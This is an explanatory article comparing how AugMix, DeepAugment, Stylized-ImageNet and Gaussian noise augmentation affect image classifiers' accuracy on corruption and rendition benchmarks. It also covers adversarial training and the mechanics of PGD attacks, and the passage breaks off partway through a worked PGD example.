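# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers trained with AugMix, DeepAugment, Stylized-ImageNet and Gaussian noise

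## Corruptions, renditions and adversarial attacks: what each test measures

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixels of a picture and picks one label from a fixed list. It learns from a large set of labelled photographs and is usually judged by its accuracy, the share of new photographs it labels correctly. Because the new photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, a classifier with high accuracy may still do badly on pictures altered in ways that hardly affect people's ability to recognize them.

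A network that labels a photograph of a lighthouse correctly may give a different answer when fog is added, or when the photograph is replaced by a cartoon of a lighthouse with flat colour in place of stone and sea. It may also mislabel an adversarial version that looks identical to the original. To make this version, an attacker who knows the network works out which direction of change in each pixel value increases the network's error, then moves each value slightly in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to a photograph in a single calculation. They shifted each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet changed its answer.

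A common corruption is a degradation, such as fog, noise, blur or JPEG compression, that doesn't depend on the classifier. A rendition is a depiction such as a cartoon, and an adversarial example is a photograph altered imperceptibly to fool the classifier. Researchers have found that some kinds of augmentation (altering training images while keeping their labels) help a great deal with corruptions and somewhat with renditions. The best studied include AugMix, DeepAugment, Stylized-ImageNet and Gaussian noise. It is less clear whether they also help against an attacker, partly because the tests measure different things.

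### An average and a worst case over the same errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both kinds of failure using a single error set, E. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. E contains every point in that space that the classifier mislabels. This definition assumes that a corrupted picture keeps the correct label of its clean original, which seems safe for moderate fog or noise but less so when the corruption nearly hides the object.

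Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy over a set of corruption functions. Let f be the classifier, let (x, y) be an image and its label drawn from the distribution D of ordinary photographs, and let c be a corruption drawn from a set C. The definition that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give is the expression on the left, and the error set allows the rewriting on the right:

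$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(c(x)\notin E)\,\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is the probability that no error lies within distance ε of a clean image. With d(x, E) for the distance from x to the nearest point of E, it is

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,d(x,E)>\varepsilon\,\big]$$

Both formulas use the same E. Corruption robustness depends on how many of the corrupted pictures fall in E, and each one that does lowers the score only by its own small share. Under the adversarial definition, a single error within ε of an image makes the whole image count as a failure, no matter how many nearby points the model classifies correctly.

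A classifier can be highly accurate on noisy images and still have no adversarial robustness. Suppose someone makes 1,000 noisy copies of every test image, and the classifier labels 999 of each thousand correctly, for an accuracy of 99.9%. If, for every image, the part of E containing the one misclassified copy extends to within ε of the clean image, the classifier's adversarial robustness is zero.

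If a corruption never moves an image further than ε, accuracy under that corruption must be at least as high as adversarial robustness at ε, because an image that is classified correctly after every change of up to ε is also classified correctly after the corruption. But fog, blur and heavy noise usually move an image far beyond the values of ε in common use, so a high adversarial score doesn't guarantee high accuracy under them. Only experiments on trained networks can therefore show how the two abilities are related.

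Researchers can measure corruption accuracy directly by running the classifier on corrupted images, but computing d(x, E) exactly for a large network would take too long. They instead run an attack, most often a step-by-step search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated limit on the change. It can only overstate the true robustness, since a better attack might find errors that this one missed.

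### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most of the experiments use two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million full-sized images in 1,000 classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard corruption tests by applying computer-generated damage to the held-out images of both collections. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C each have 15 main corruptions:

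- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to extreme, which makes 75 versions of each test image, or 750,000 images for CIFAR-10.

The benchmark discourages training on its 15 corruptions because it is meant to test how a network handles corruptions it has not seen. It includes four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods. This rule matters for Gaussian noise augmentation because a network trained on noisy images has already seen one of the 15 corruptions, and two others closely resemble it. Ford and colleagues leave Gaussian noise out of their overall averages for this or a similar reason, but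 other researchers do not always do so.

File format also affects corruption scores. The public ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also carries traces of compression. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on Gaussian noise against the most severe noise in the benchmark. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the published files, although a person can hardly tell the two sets of images apart. Corruption scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name.

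The summary score on CIFAR-10-C is the network's error averaged over the corruptions and severities (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019, *AugMix*). An error of 27% means that the network misclassifies 27% of the corrupted pictures, so its corruption accuracy is 73%.

ImageNet-C results usually come as mean corruption error (mCE), which needs more unpacking. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a fixed reference. For a network f and a corruption c, with E now standing for an error rate at severity s,

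$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and mCE is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and a network that does worse than AlexNet can score above 100.

For fog, AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 81.9%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that serves as the workhorse of this literature, has a corruption error of 66 on fog. Its plain error there is therefore about 0.66 × 81.9%, or 54%. The same arithmetic on three other corruptions gives quite different relations between the two figures:

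| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | about 71% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | about 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | about 32% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | about 47% |

ResNet-50 has nearly equal corruption errors on Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, but it misclassifies far more of the noisy images. Its mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7. Converting each corruption error back to a plain error rate and averaging gives roughly 61%, or a corruption accuracy of about 39%, compared with a clean error of 23.9%. Reading the mCE as the percentage of images misclassified therefore overestimates how often the network fails.

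### ImageNet-R

Unlike corruptions, which degrade a particular photograph, renditions are separate depictions of an object, such as cartoons or origami. ImageNet's creators told annotators to accept only photographs and reject paintings and drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected the kinds of images ImageNet had excluded into ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They searched mainly on Flickr, using terms such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami" and "tattoo". Paid annotators then picked out the true examples, and graduate students checked the result. The team chose classes partly by how many renditions existed (strawberries were easier to find than radiators) and avoided distinctions that would be too hard for the annotators, such as telling a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier.

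Rendition accuracy is the share of renditions that a network labels correctly. ResNet-50 mislabels 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions, so its rendition accuracy is about 36%.

Like corruption accuracy, ImageNet-R accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pictures that nobody chose with a particular network in mind. Unlike the corruption tests, ImageNet-R has no severity scale and no clean originals. A cartoon lighthouse has no original photograph from which to measure a distance ε. A gain on ImageNet-R suggests that a network relies less on photographic texture, but the benchmark does not measure whether the network also makes fewer errors on images very close to ordinary photographs.

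### Norms and budgets

The adversarial definition depends on how one measures distance, and on how much distance the attacker may use. That allowance is the budget, ε. Write δ for the change to an image, a list with one entry for every red, green and blue value. Two measures of its size, called norms, dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

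The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels spaced 1/255 apart, which is why attack budgets are often written as fractions with a denominator of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image at once, each by up to two levels. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could change one value by half its full range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each.

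The usual attack budgets today are those of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks with defences against attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists them as ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget is more severe than the ℓ2 budget, because moving every value by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

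A classifier's accuracy under attack can only fall as the perturbation budget ε grows. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0, and any classifier fails at a large enough ε because the attacker can replace the whole image. A network that scores 30% at ε = 8/255 is therefore much more robust than one that scores 30% at ε = 1/255.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to practise against the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a minimum over a maximum:

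$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the loss L measures how wrong its answer is. At each training step, the inner search looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. Because the weights have changed, the next step needs a new search.

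Adversarial training is a form of augmentation, but its alterations depend on the network, whereas random noise does not. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step method, with a large ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, to attack a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. They explained that a random change has, on average, no component along the direction that increases the network's error, so most noisy examples do little to prepare it for an attack. The digits were simple and the attack was weak by later standards, but the limit on each pixel was the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of direction.

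Adversarial training works well on harder images, but far from perfectly. For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, RobustBench lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% adversarial accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% adversarial accuracy, and the best entry in April 2026 reaches 73.71%, using 300 million synthetic training images. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same or the closest standard design and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues say the method makes training take about ten times as long.

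### One cause or two

Corruption robustness has required a smaller sacrifice in clean accuracy. The top entry on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10-C has a corruption accuracy of 92.78% and a clean accuracy of 96.56%, so it loses little or no accuracy on ordinary photographs. If corruptions such as fog and adversarial attacks cause failures for the same reason, an augmentation that fixes one kind of failure should help with the other, and developers could get at least part of the benefit of adversarial training without its drawbacks. If the reasons are separate, a network may classify corrupted images very well and still misclassify slightly altered versions of almost every clean image.

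Two papers from 2019 give opposing accounts of how adversarial robustness relates to robustness to common perturbations such as noise. Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images arise from the same underlying phenomenon, so progress on either should bring progress on the other. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici conclude from experiments with augmented and adversarially trained networks that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

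## How the four augmentations work and what they gain on corruptions and renditions

All four augmentations alter a labelled photograph and keep its label. AugMix blends several lightly edited copies of the photograph. DeepAugment runs it through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) repaints it in the style of an artwork, and Gaussian augmentation adds a random number to every pixel value. The augmentation determines which changes a network is trained on, and so how closely they resemble those made by an attack.

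### AugMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in December 2019, uses nine simple operations. Five are geometric, such as rotating, shearing or shifting the picture, and four alter its colours, such as posterizing (reducing the number of brightness levels) or solarizing (inverting the bright values). The team left out changes of contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness, and all blurring and noise, because these would overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

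To make one altered picture from a photograph x, the program takes four steps:

1. It draws three mixing weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter set to 1. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and all such combinations are equally likely.
2. It builds three chains. Each chain applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations to the photograph, one after another and at random strengths.
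3. It adds the three results together, pixel by pixel, using the mixing weights.
4. It draws a number m from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and blends the mixture with the original photograph.

As a formula,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

Mixing the images produced by short chains of edits with each other and with the original adds variety while keeping the object visible, whereas a long chain can make the picture unrecognizable.

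In a photograph of a lighthouse, one red value on the white tower might be 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. AugMix's first chain rotates the picture, so that sky with a value of 0.40 lands on that spot. The second chain shifts the picture slightly and posterizes it, which leaves 0.75. The third solarizes it, which turns 0.80 into 0.20. With mixing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture has a value of 0.465. If m, the weight on the original image, is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.465, or about 0.60. That is a drop of about 51 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet allows an attacker to change each value by only 4. The whole picture looks like a multiple exposure, with faint displaced towers around the real one.

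AugMix has an optional second part, the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss (JSD), which penalizes the network for giving different answers to a photograph and two AugMix copies of it. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the class probabilities that the network assigns to the original and the two copies, and let M be their average. The penalty is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{M(y)}$$

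The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities p differ from M, and it is zero when they are equal. For example, a network might split all its probability between "lighthouse" and "castle", giving "lighthouse" 0.9 on the original and one copy but 0.6 on the other copy. The average for "lighthouse" is 0.8, and the penalty is about 0.06. The penalty would be zero if all three predictions were identical, and it would reach its maximum of about 1.10 if the network gave each image a different class with probability 1.

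Training minimizes the ordinary loss on the original photograph plus λ times this penalty, where λ is a fixed weight. The correct label is used only in the loss on the original, since the two copies appear only in the penalty. Each training step processes three pictures for every photograph.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of AugMix contributes on CIFAR-10-C, using a Wide ResNet, a common network for small images. Ordinary training gave an average error of 26.9%. Applying one random chain to each training image reduced it to 17.0%. Mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1% without the consistency loss and 11.2% with it. At least on this data, most of the gain came from more varied training images.

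AugMix also makes predictions more stable under small changes that are not chosen to cause errors. In short sequences where a CIFAR-10 picture gradually changes, for example by brightening or tilting, the predicted label changed between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time after ordinary training, 2.2% after adversarial training and 1.6% after AugMix, averaged over four networks. AugMix also avoided the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks. Clean error was 5.1% with AugMix and 17.3% with adversarial training.

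On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the clean error of a ResNet-50 from 23.9% to 22.4% and its mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the previous section had an mCE of 76.7 rather than 80.6 because the two baselines were trained with different codebases. For mCEs from the AugMix paper, the right baseline is 80.6.

### DeepAugment

Hendrycks and a partly different set of colleagues introduced DeepAugment in 2020, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It uses two existing image-to-image networks, which take in a picture and return a picture. CAE, an autoencoder, compresses a picture into a compact code and then reconstructs it. EDSR, a super-resolution model, turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one.

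DeepAugment loads the normal weights of one of these networks and applies randomly chosen distortions to them, such as setting some to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them. It then passes the photograph through the altered network. It can also distort the values passed between layers, for example by dropping some or negating a random part of them. The object usually stays recognizable, but the picture changes in many more ways than under a rotation or a shift.

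The published pseudocode draws new signal distortions for every picture but redraws the weight distortions with a probability of only 5%, so about 20 pictures in a row share the same distorted weights. The program saves its output as an extra training set, which the classifier uses together with the ordinary photographs.

CAE and EDSR each help alone, and they help more together. With a ResNet-50, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an mCE of 76.7 for ordinary training, 67.0 with CAE, 64.0 with EDSR and 60.4 with both. They say that they did not choose the distortions carefully. They also tested Noise2Net, a variant that replaces CAE and EDSR with a small, untrained network with random weights. Its error on ImageNet-R was 57.6%, slightly below the 57.8% for CAE and EDSR together. The benefit on renditions therefore doesn't depend on what CAE and EDSR had learned.

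### Stylized-ImageNet

SIN was created to counter networks' bias towards texture. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture pointed to different classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, followed by indri (a lemur) and black swan. People tend to classify such pictures by shape.

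The researchers built SIN by running ImageNet photographs through a style-transfer program, which keeps the layout of a picture but replaces its colours and textures with those of an artwork. The label stays the same. Since a picture of any class can have the texture of any painting, texture is almost useless for predicting the class. ResNet-50 learns textures from ordinary ImageNet, but the same design learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on SIN.

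Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, describe one common method of style transfer, adaptive instance normalization. A trained network first turns the photograph and the artwork into feature maps, grids of numbers that record where certain visual patterns occur. Let c be a feature map of the photograph and s the matching map of the artwork, with means μ and standard deviations σ. The method computes

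$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

and a second network, the decoder, turns the result back into a picture. If the photograph's map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the artwork's map has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, a value of 3 becomes 3 × (3 − 2)/1 + 5 = 8. Places where the pattern was stronger than average in the photograph are still stronger than average, which preserves the layout. The overall level and spread now come from the artwork.

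Most later experiments train on ordinary and stylized images together. In the AugMix paper, this lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 73.3 but raised its clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%. Adding AugMix lowered the mCE to 64.9 (64.1 in the paper's running text) and the clean error to 25.2%. Of the two methods, only SIN reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian augmentation replaces a training image x with x + η, where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I). This adds independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each pixel value. For an image with d values, the Euclidean length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√d. With σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 5.5, or 11 times the usual ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5.

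The share of training images that receive noise makes a considerable difference. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, compared noise on every training image with noise on half of each batch (the group of images a network processes before each weight update). They used an 18-layer ResNet and tried several values of σ for each version. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.6% with ordinary training to 80.5% with noise on every image and 85.0% with noise on half. Clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.5% with noise on every image and 93.2% with noise on half.

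The half-noise version does better partly because a network trained only on noisy images can overfit to one noise level. Ford and colleagues used a third version, which adds noise to every image but draws a new standard deviation for each one, between zero and a maximum. Results labelled "Gaussian augmentation" can therefore come from quite different training methods.

These averages also overstate the method's benefit. Kireev and colleagues found that it greatly improved accuracy on the noise corruptions but reduced it on the weather and digital groups.

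A similar pattern appears on full ImageNet with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel value by 1 plus a random number. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, speckle augmentation lowered ResNet-50's corruption errors on the three noise types from 80–83 to 47–55, but its errors on fog and brightness stayed at 66 and 57.

### Random alterations and the network's gradient

AugMix draws its operations and weights before the classifier processes the picture. DeepAugment uses a neural network separate from the classifier, which it distorts at random. SIN takes its textures from artworks, and Gaussian augmentation takes its noise from a fixed distribution. The consistency loss in AugMix depends on the classifier's predictions, but these don't affect how AugMix makes the copies.

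Training with any of these methods computes a gradient with respect to the weights, which shows how to adjust them. An attack needs the gradient with respect to the pixel values, which shows what small change to the picture raises the loss fastest. None of the four augmentations uses this second gradient. An altered picture can therefore be far from the original, like the lighthouse above, and still contain very little of the change an attacker would choose. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the same explanation for why random noise failed to protect their digit classifier.

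### Results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

*The Many Faces of Robustness* compares most of these methods on the same network, ResNet-50. Rendition accuracy here is 100% minus the paper's error on ImageNet-R. The last row is a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Rendition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 76.7 | 36.1% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3 | 37.9% |
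| Style transfer (SIN) | 25.4% | 69.3 | 41.5% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 41.1% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 42.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 46.8% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 94.0 | 31.4% |

Together, DeepAugment and AugMix lower mCE by 23.1 points, compared with 16.3 for DeepAugment alone and 11.4 for AugMix alone, and reduce clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. The adversarially trained network does worse than the ordinary one in all three columns, and worse than AlexNet on fog, contrast and brightness. It was trained with one particular budget and had a very high clean error, so its results do not show that every form of adversarial training harms corruption accuracy.

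DeepAugment and AugMix together also outperform a much larger training set on corruptions, but not on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues compared two versions of a bigger network, ResNeXt-101. One was first trained on about a billion labelled Instagram images, and the other was trained on ordinary ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix. The augmented network had a lower mCE, 44.5 against 51.7, but its error on ImageNet-R was 47.9%, against 24.2% for the Instagram network. Instagram contains many drawings and paintings, so the Instagram network had probably trained on images like those in ImageNet-R.

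Results on computer-generated blur might not hold for real blur, so the team also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. AugMix and DeepAugment helped on these too, but the gain was modest. ResNet-50 mislabelled 58.7% of the photographs after ordinary training, 54.4% after AugMix, 54.2% after DeepAugment and 51.7% after both.

These gains do not carry over to every kind of unfamiliar picture. In one test, networks trained on photographs of North American shopfronts had to classify shopfronts in France. The error was 56.7% with ordinary training, 55.4% with AugMix and about 59% with either DeepAugment or style transfer. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and none of the augmentations adds that kind of variety.

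### Uneven gains on renditions

In the table above, AugMix, DeepAugment and SIN each raise rendition accuracy by 5 to 6 points. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that networks rely too heavily on texture, since all three methods disturb texture and renditions have unusual textures. Kireev and colleagues obtained much less favourable results on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. Their rendition test, ImageNet-100-R, consists of the ImageNet-R pictures from those classes.

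| Training, on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Rendition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 33.2% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 86.4% | 46.7% | 31.2% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 83.8% | 55.2% | 32.6% |
| AugMix without the consistency loss | 86.7% | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| SIN | 86.6% | 53.7% | 35.1% |

AugMix raised corruption accuracy by 4.8 points but lowered rendition accuracy by 1.7 points. SIN improved both, but its 1.9-point gain on renditions was about a third of its gain in the larger study. Gaussian noise reduced rendition accuracy in both versions.

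Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement about AugMix. Kireev and colleagues used a smaller network and far fewer classes, and they chose their methods' settings for corruption accuracy, which they say probably lowered the scores on other tests. They also trained the AugMix network in this comparison without the consistency loss. Adding it raised corruption accuracy on these images from 52.3% to 59.3%, a larger gain than AugMix without it made over ordinary training. They do not report its effect on renditions, so these experiments don't show whether it would have turned the drop there into a gain.

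SIN is the only method that helped with renditions in both studies, and its training pictures most resemble paintings. A network can evidently improve a lot on corrupted photographs without improving on drawings.

### Augmentations help most with corruptions that resemble them

AugMix leaves out blur and noise operations, but some of its training images still resemble the test corruptions. For example, a mixture of slightly shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie tested how much such resemblances matter. They first trained CIFAR-10 networks with one type of operation each and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifting and shearing clearly reduced the error, but colour operations did not.

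They then measured resemblance numerically. A trained network turns each picture into a list of features, the values in its last hidden layer. For any alteration t, whether an augmentation or a corruption, they define f(t) as the average change in these features when t is applied to a sample of pictures. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

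where A is a large random sample of alterations from the scheme, and the second term is the average over random versions of the corruption. The minimum means that only the closest sample counts. A scheme can produce thousands of alterations that look nothing like motion blur and still be close to it, as long as a few do.

An experiment supports using a minimum. The team trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, varying the share of each. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. A few similar examples seem to be enough, and the dissimilar ones seem to do little harm.

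In their main test, Mintun and colleagues trained with each of the 512 subsets of the nine AugMix operations. Subsets closer to a corruption generally gave lower error on it. The rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 when the two orderings agree exactly, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, with brightness among the exceptions.

The individual ImageNet-C scores fit this account. In the comparison of ResNet-50 networks above, AugMix reduced the corruption error on motion blur from 78 to 59 and on zoom blur from 80 to 64, but on fog only from 66 to 65. DeepAugment reduced the error on zoom blur only from 80 to 76, but on pixelation from 77 to 48. Most of the improvement on pixelation came from EDSR, the network for enlarging pictures. Training with EDSR alone gave an error of 46, while training with CAE alone gave 63.

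If resemblance explains much of the gain, the augmentations should help less with corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including sparkles, checkerboards and ripple-like sine waves. They set the severities so that the new test, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), would be about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. The table gives plain error rates, not mCE. Patch Gaussian, a variant of Gaussian augmentation, adds noise only within a square patch.

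| Training, ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| SIN | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Every augmentation helps less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian's advantage shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.1, AugMix's from 8.9 to 5.3, and that of DeepAugment and AugMix combined from 17.1 to 9.4. The combination lowers the error on one type of patterned noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on dark sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. A different choice of 10 corruptions could therefore have produced quite different averages.

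The new test does not seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues found no consistent rise in error for five networks whose robustness came mainly from other things, such as their design or a larger training set. SIN fits the explanation less well, because its advantage fell from 5.7 points to 1.9 even though stylized pictures look unlike every corruption in ImageNet-C. The team suggests that SIN helps mainly with fine, rapidly varying patterns, which are less common in the new set.

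In these results, AugMix and DeepAugment still help on corruptions unlike their training images, but less. The gains may not carry over to adversarial attacks, because the augmentations work best when at least a few training images resemble the test images, and none of the four methods deliberately produces anything like an adversarial perturbation.

### Corruption scores in 2025 and 2026

The original AugMix and DeepAugment scores are six or seven years old, and researchers have since developed many other augmentations, including PixMix, which mixes training pictures with fractals. In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues reported a corruption accuracy of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly above the 92.78% of the top RobustBench entry, and a clean accuracy of 97.01%. Their method extends the idea behind SIN. It mixes ordinary photographs with synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of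 image generator, and repaints some of each in the style of paintings. It also applies random simple edits, erases parts of pictures and adds patches of noise.

In reruns on the same type of network, a Wide ResNet, ordinary training reached 71.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, AugMix 86.57%, and AugMix with DeepAugment 88.72%. The new method reached 92.41% in the same comparison, and a longer training run raised this to 93.54%. On CIFAR-10-C̄, the small-image version of the test with dissimilar corruptions, the longer run reached 88.4%, so the method still depends somewhat on the familiar benchmark.

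Accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. The same paper reports 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes. For TinyImageNet-C, which uses a reduced version of ImageNet, its results table gives 50.15% and its abstract gives 50.86%.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) reports results on full ImageNet for a method that changes the classifier's earliest layers during the first part of training. The method compares the features these layers compute for clean and corrupted pictures, keeps those that change least, and replaces the others with rearranged copies of the kept ones, for instance by flipping their weights. With an up-to-date training procedure, it lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 66.5 to 61.5. It also lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger network, from 53.6 to 50.7, but that network's clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.9%.

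The older augmentations remain competitive on mCE. ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 53.6 in 2020, the same as ConvNeXt-base without the new method, and ResNeXt-101 with the same pair reached 44.5. Comparisons across papers are rough, since Yang and colleagues measured 72.8 for their own AugMix network, while the 2020 study reported 65.3. But ConvNeXt-base has a much lower error on clean photographs, at 16.0% compared with 24.2% for the augmented ResNet-50.

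## How PGD and AutoAttack test a classifier, and how to read the score

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which the four augmentations do not use. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute this gradient in one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as a single training step. The gradient is accurate only near the image at which the attacker computed it, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one.

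### PGD step by step

For an ℓ∞ budget, Mądry and colleagues write one step of PGD as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

where xᵗ is the altered picture after t steps. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then brings the picture back inside the budget. It cuts any change larger than ε to ε, and it moves any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its Euclidean length exceeds ε.

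Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, and an attack changes them by u and v, measured in brightness levels of 1/255. The budget is 8 levels and the step size is 3. Suppose also that the attack raises the loss by 5u + 2v − uv from its value on the clean picture, and that the predicted class changes once this increase exceeds 50. The gradient is (5 − v, 2 − u).

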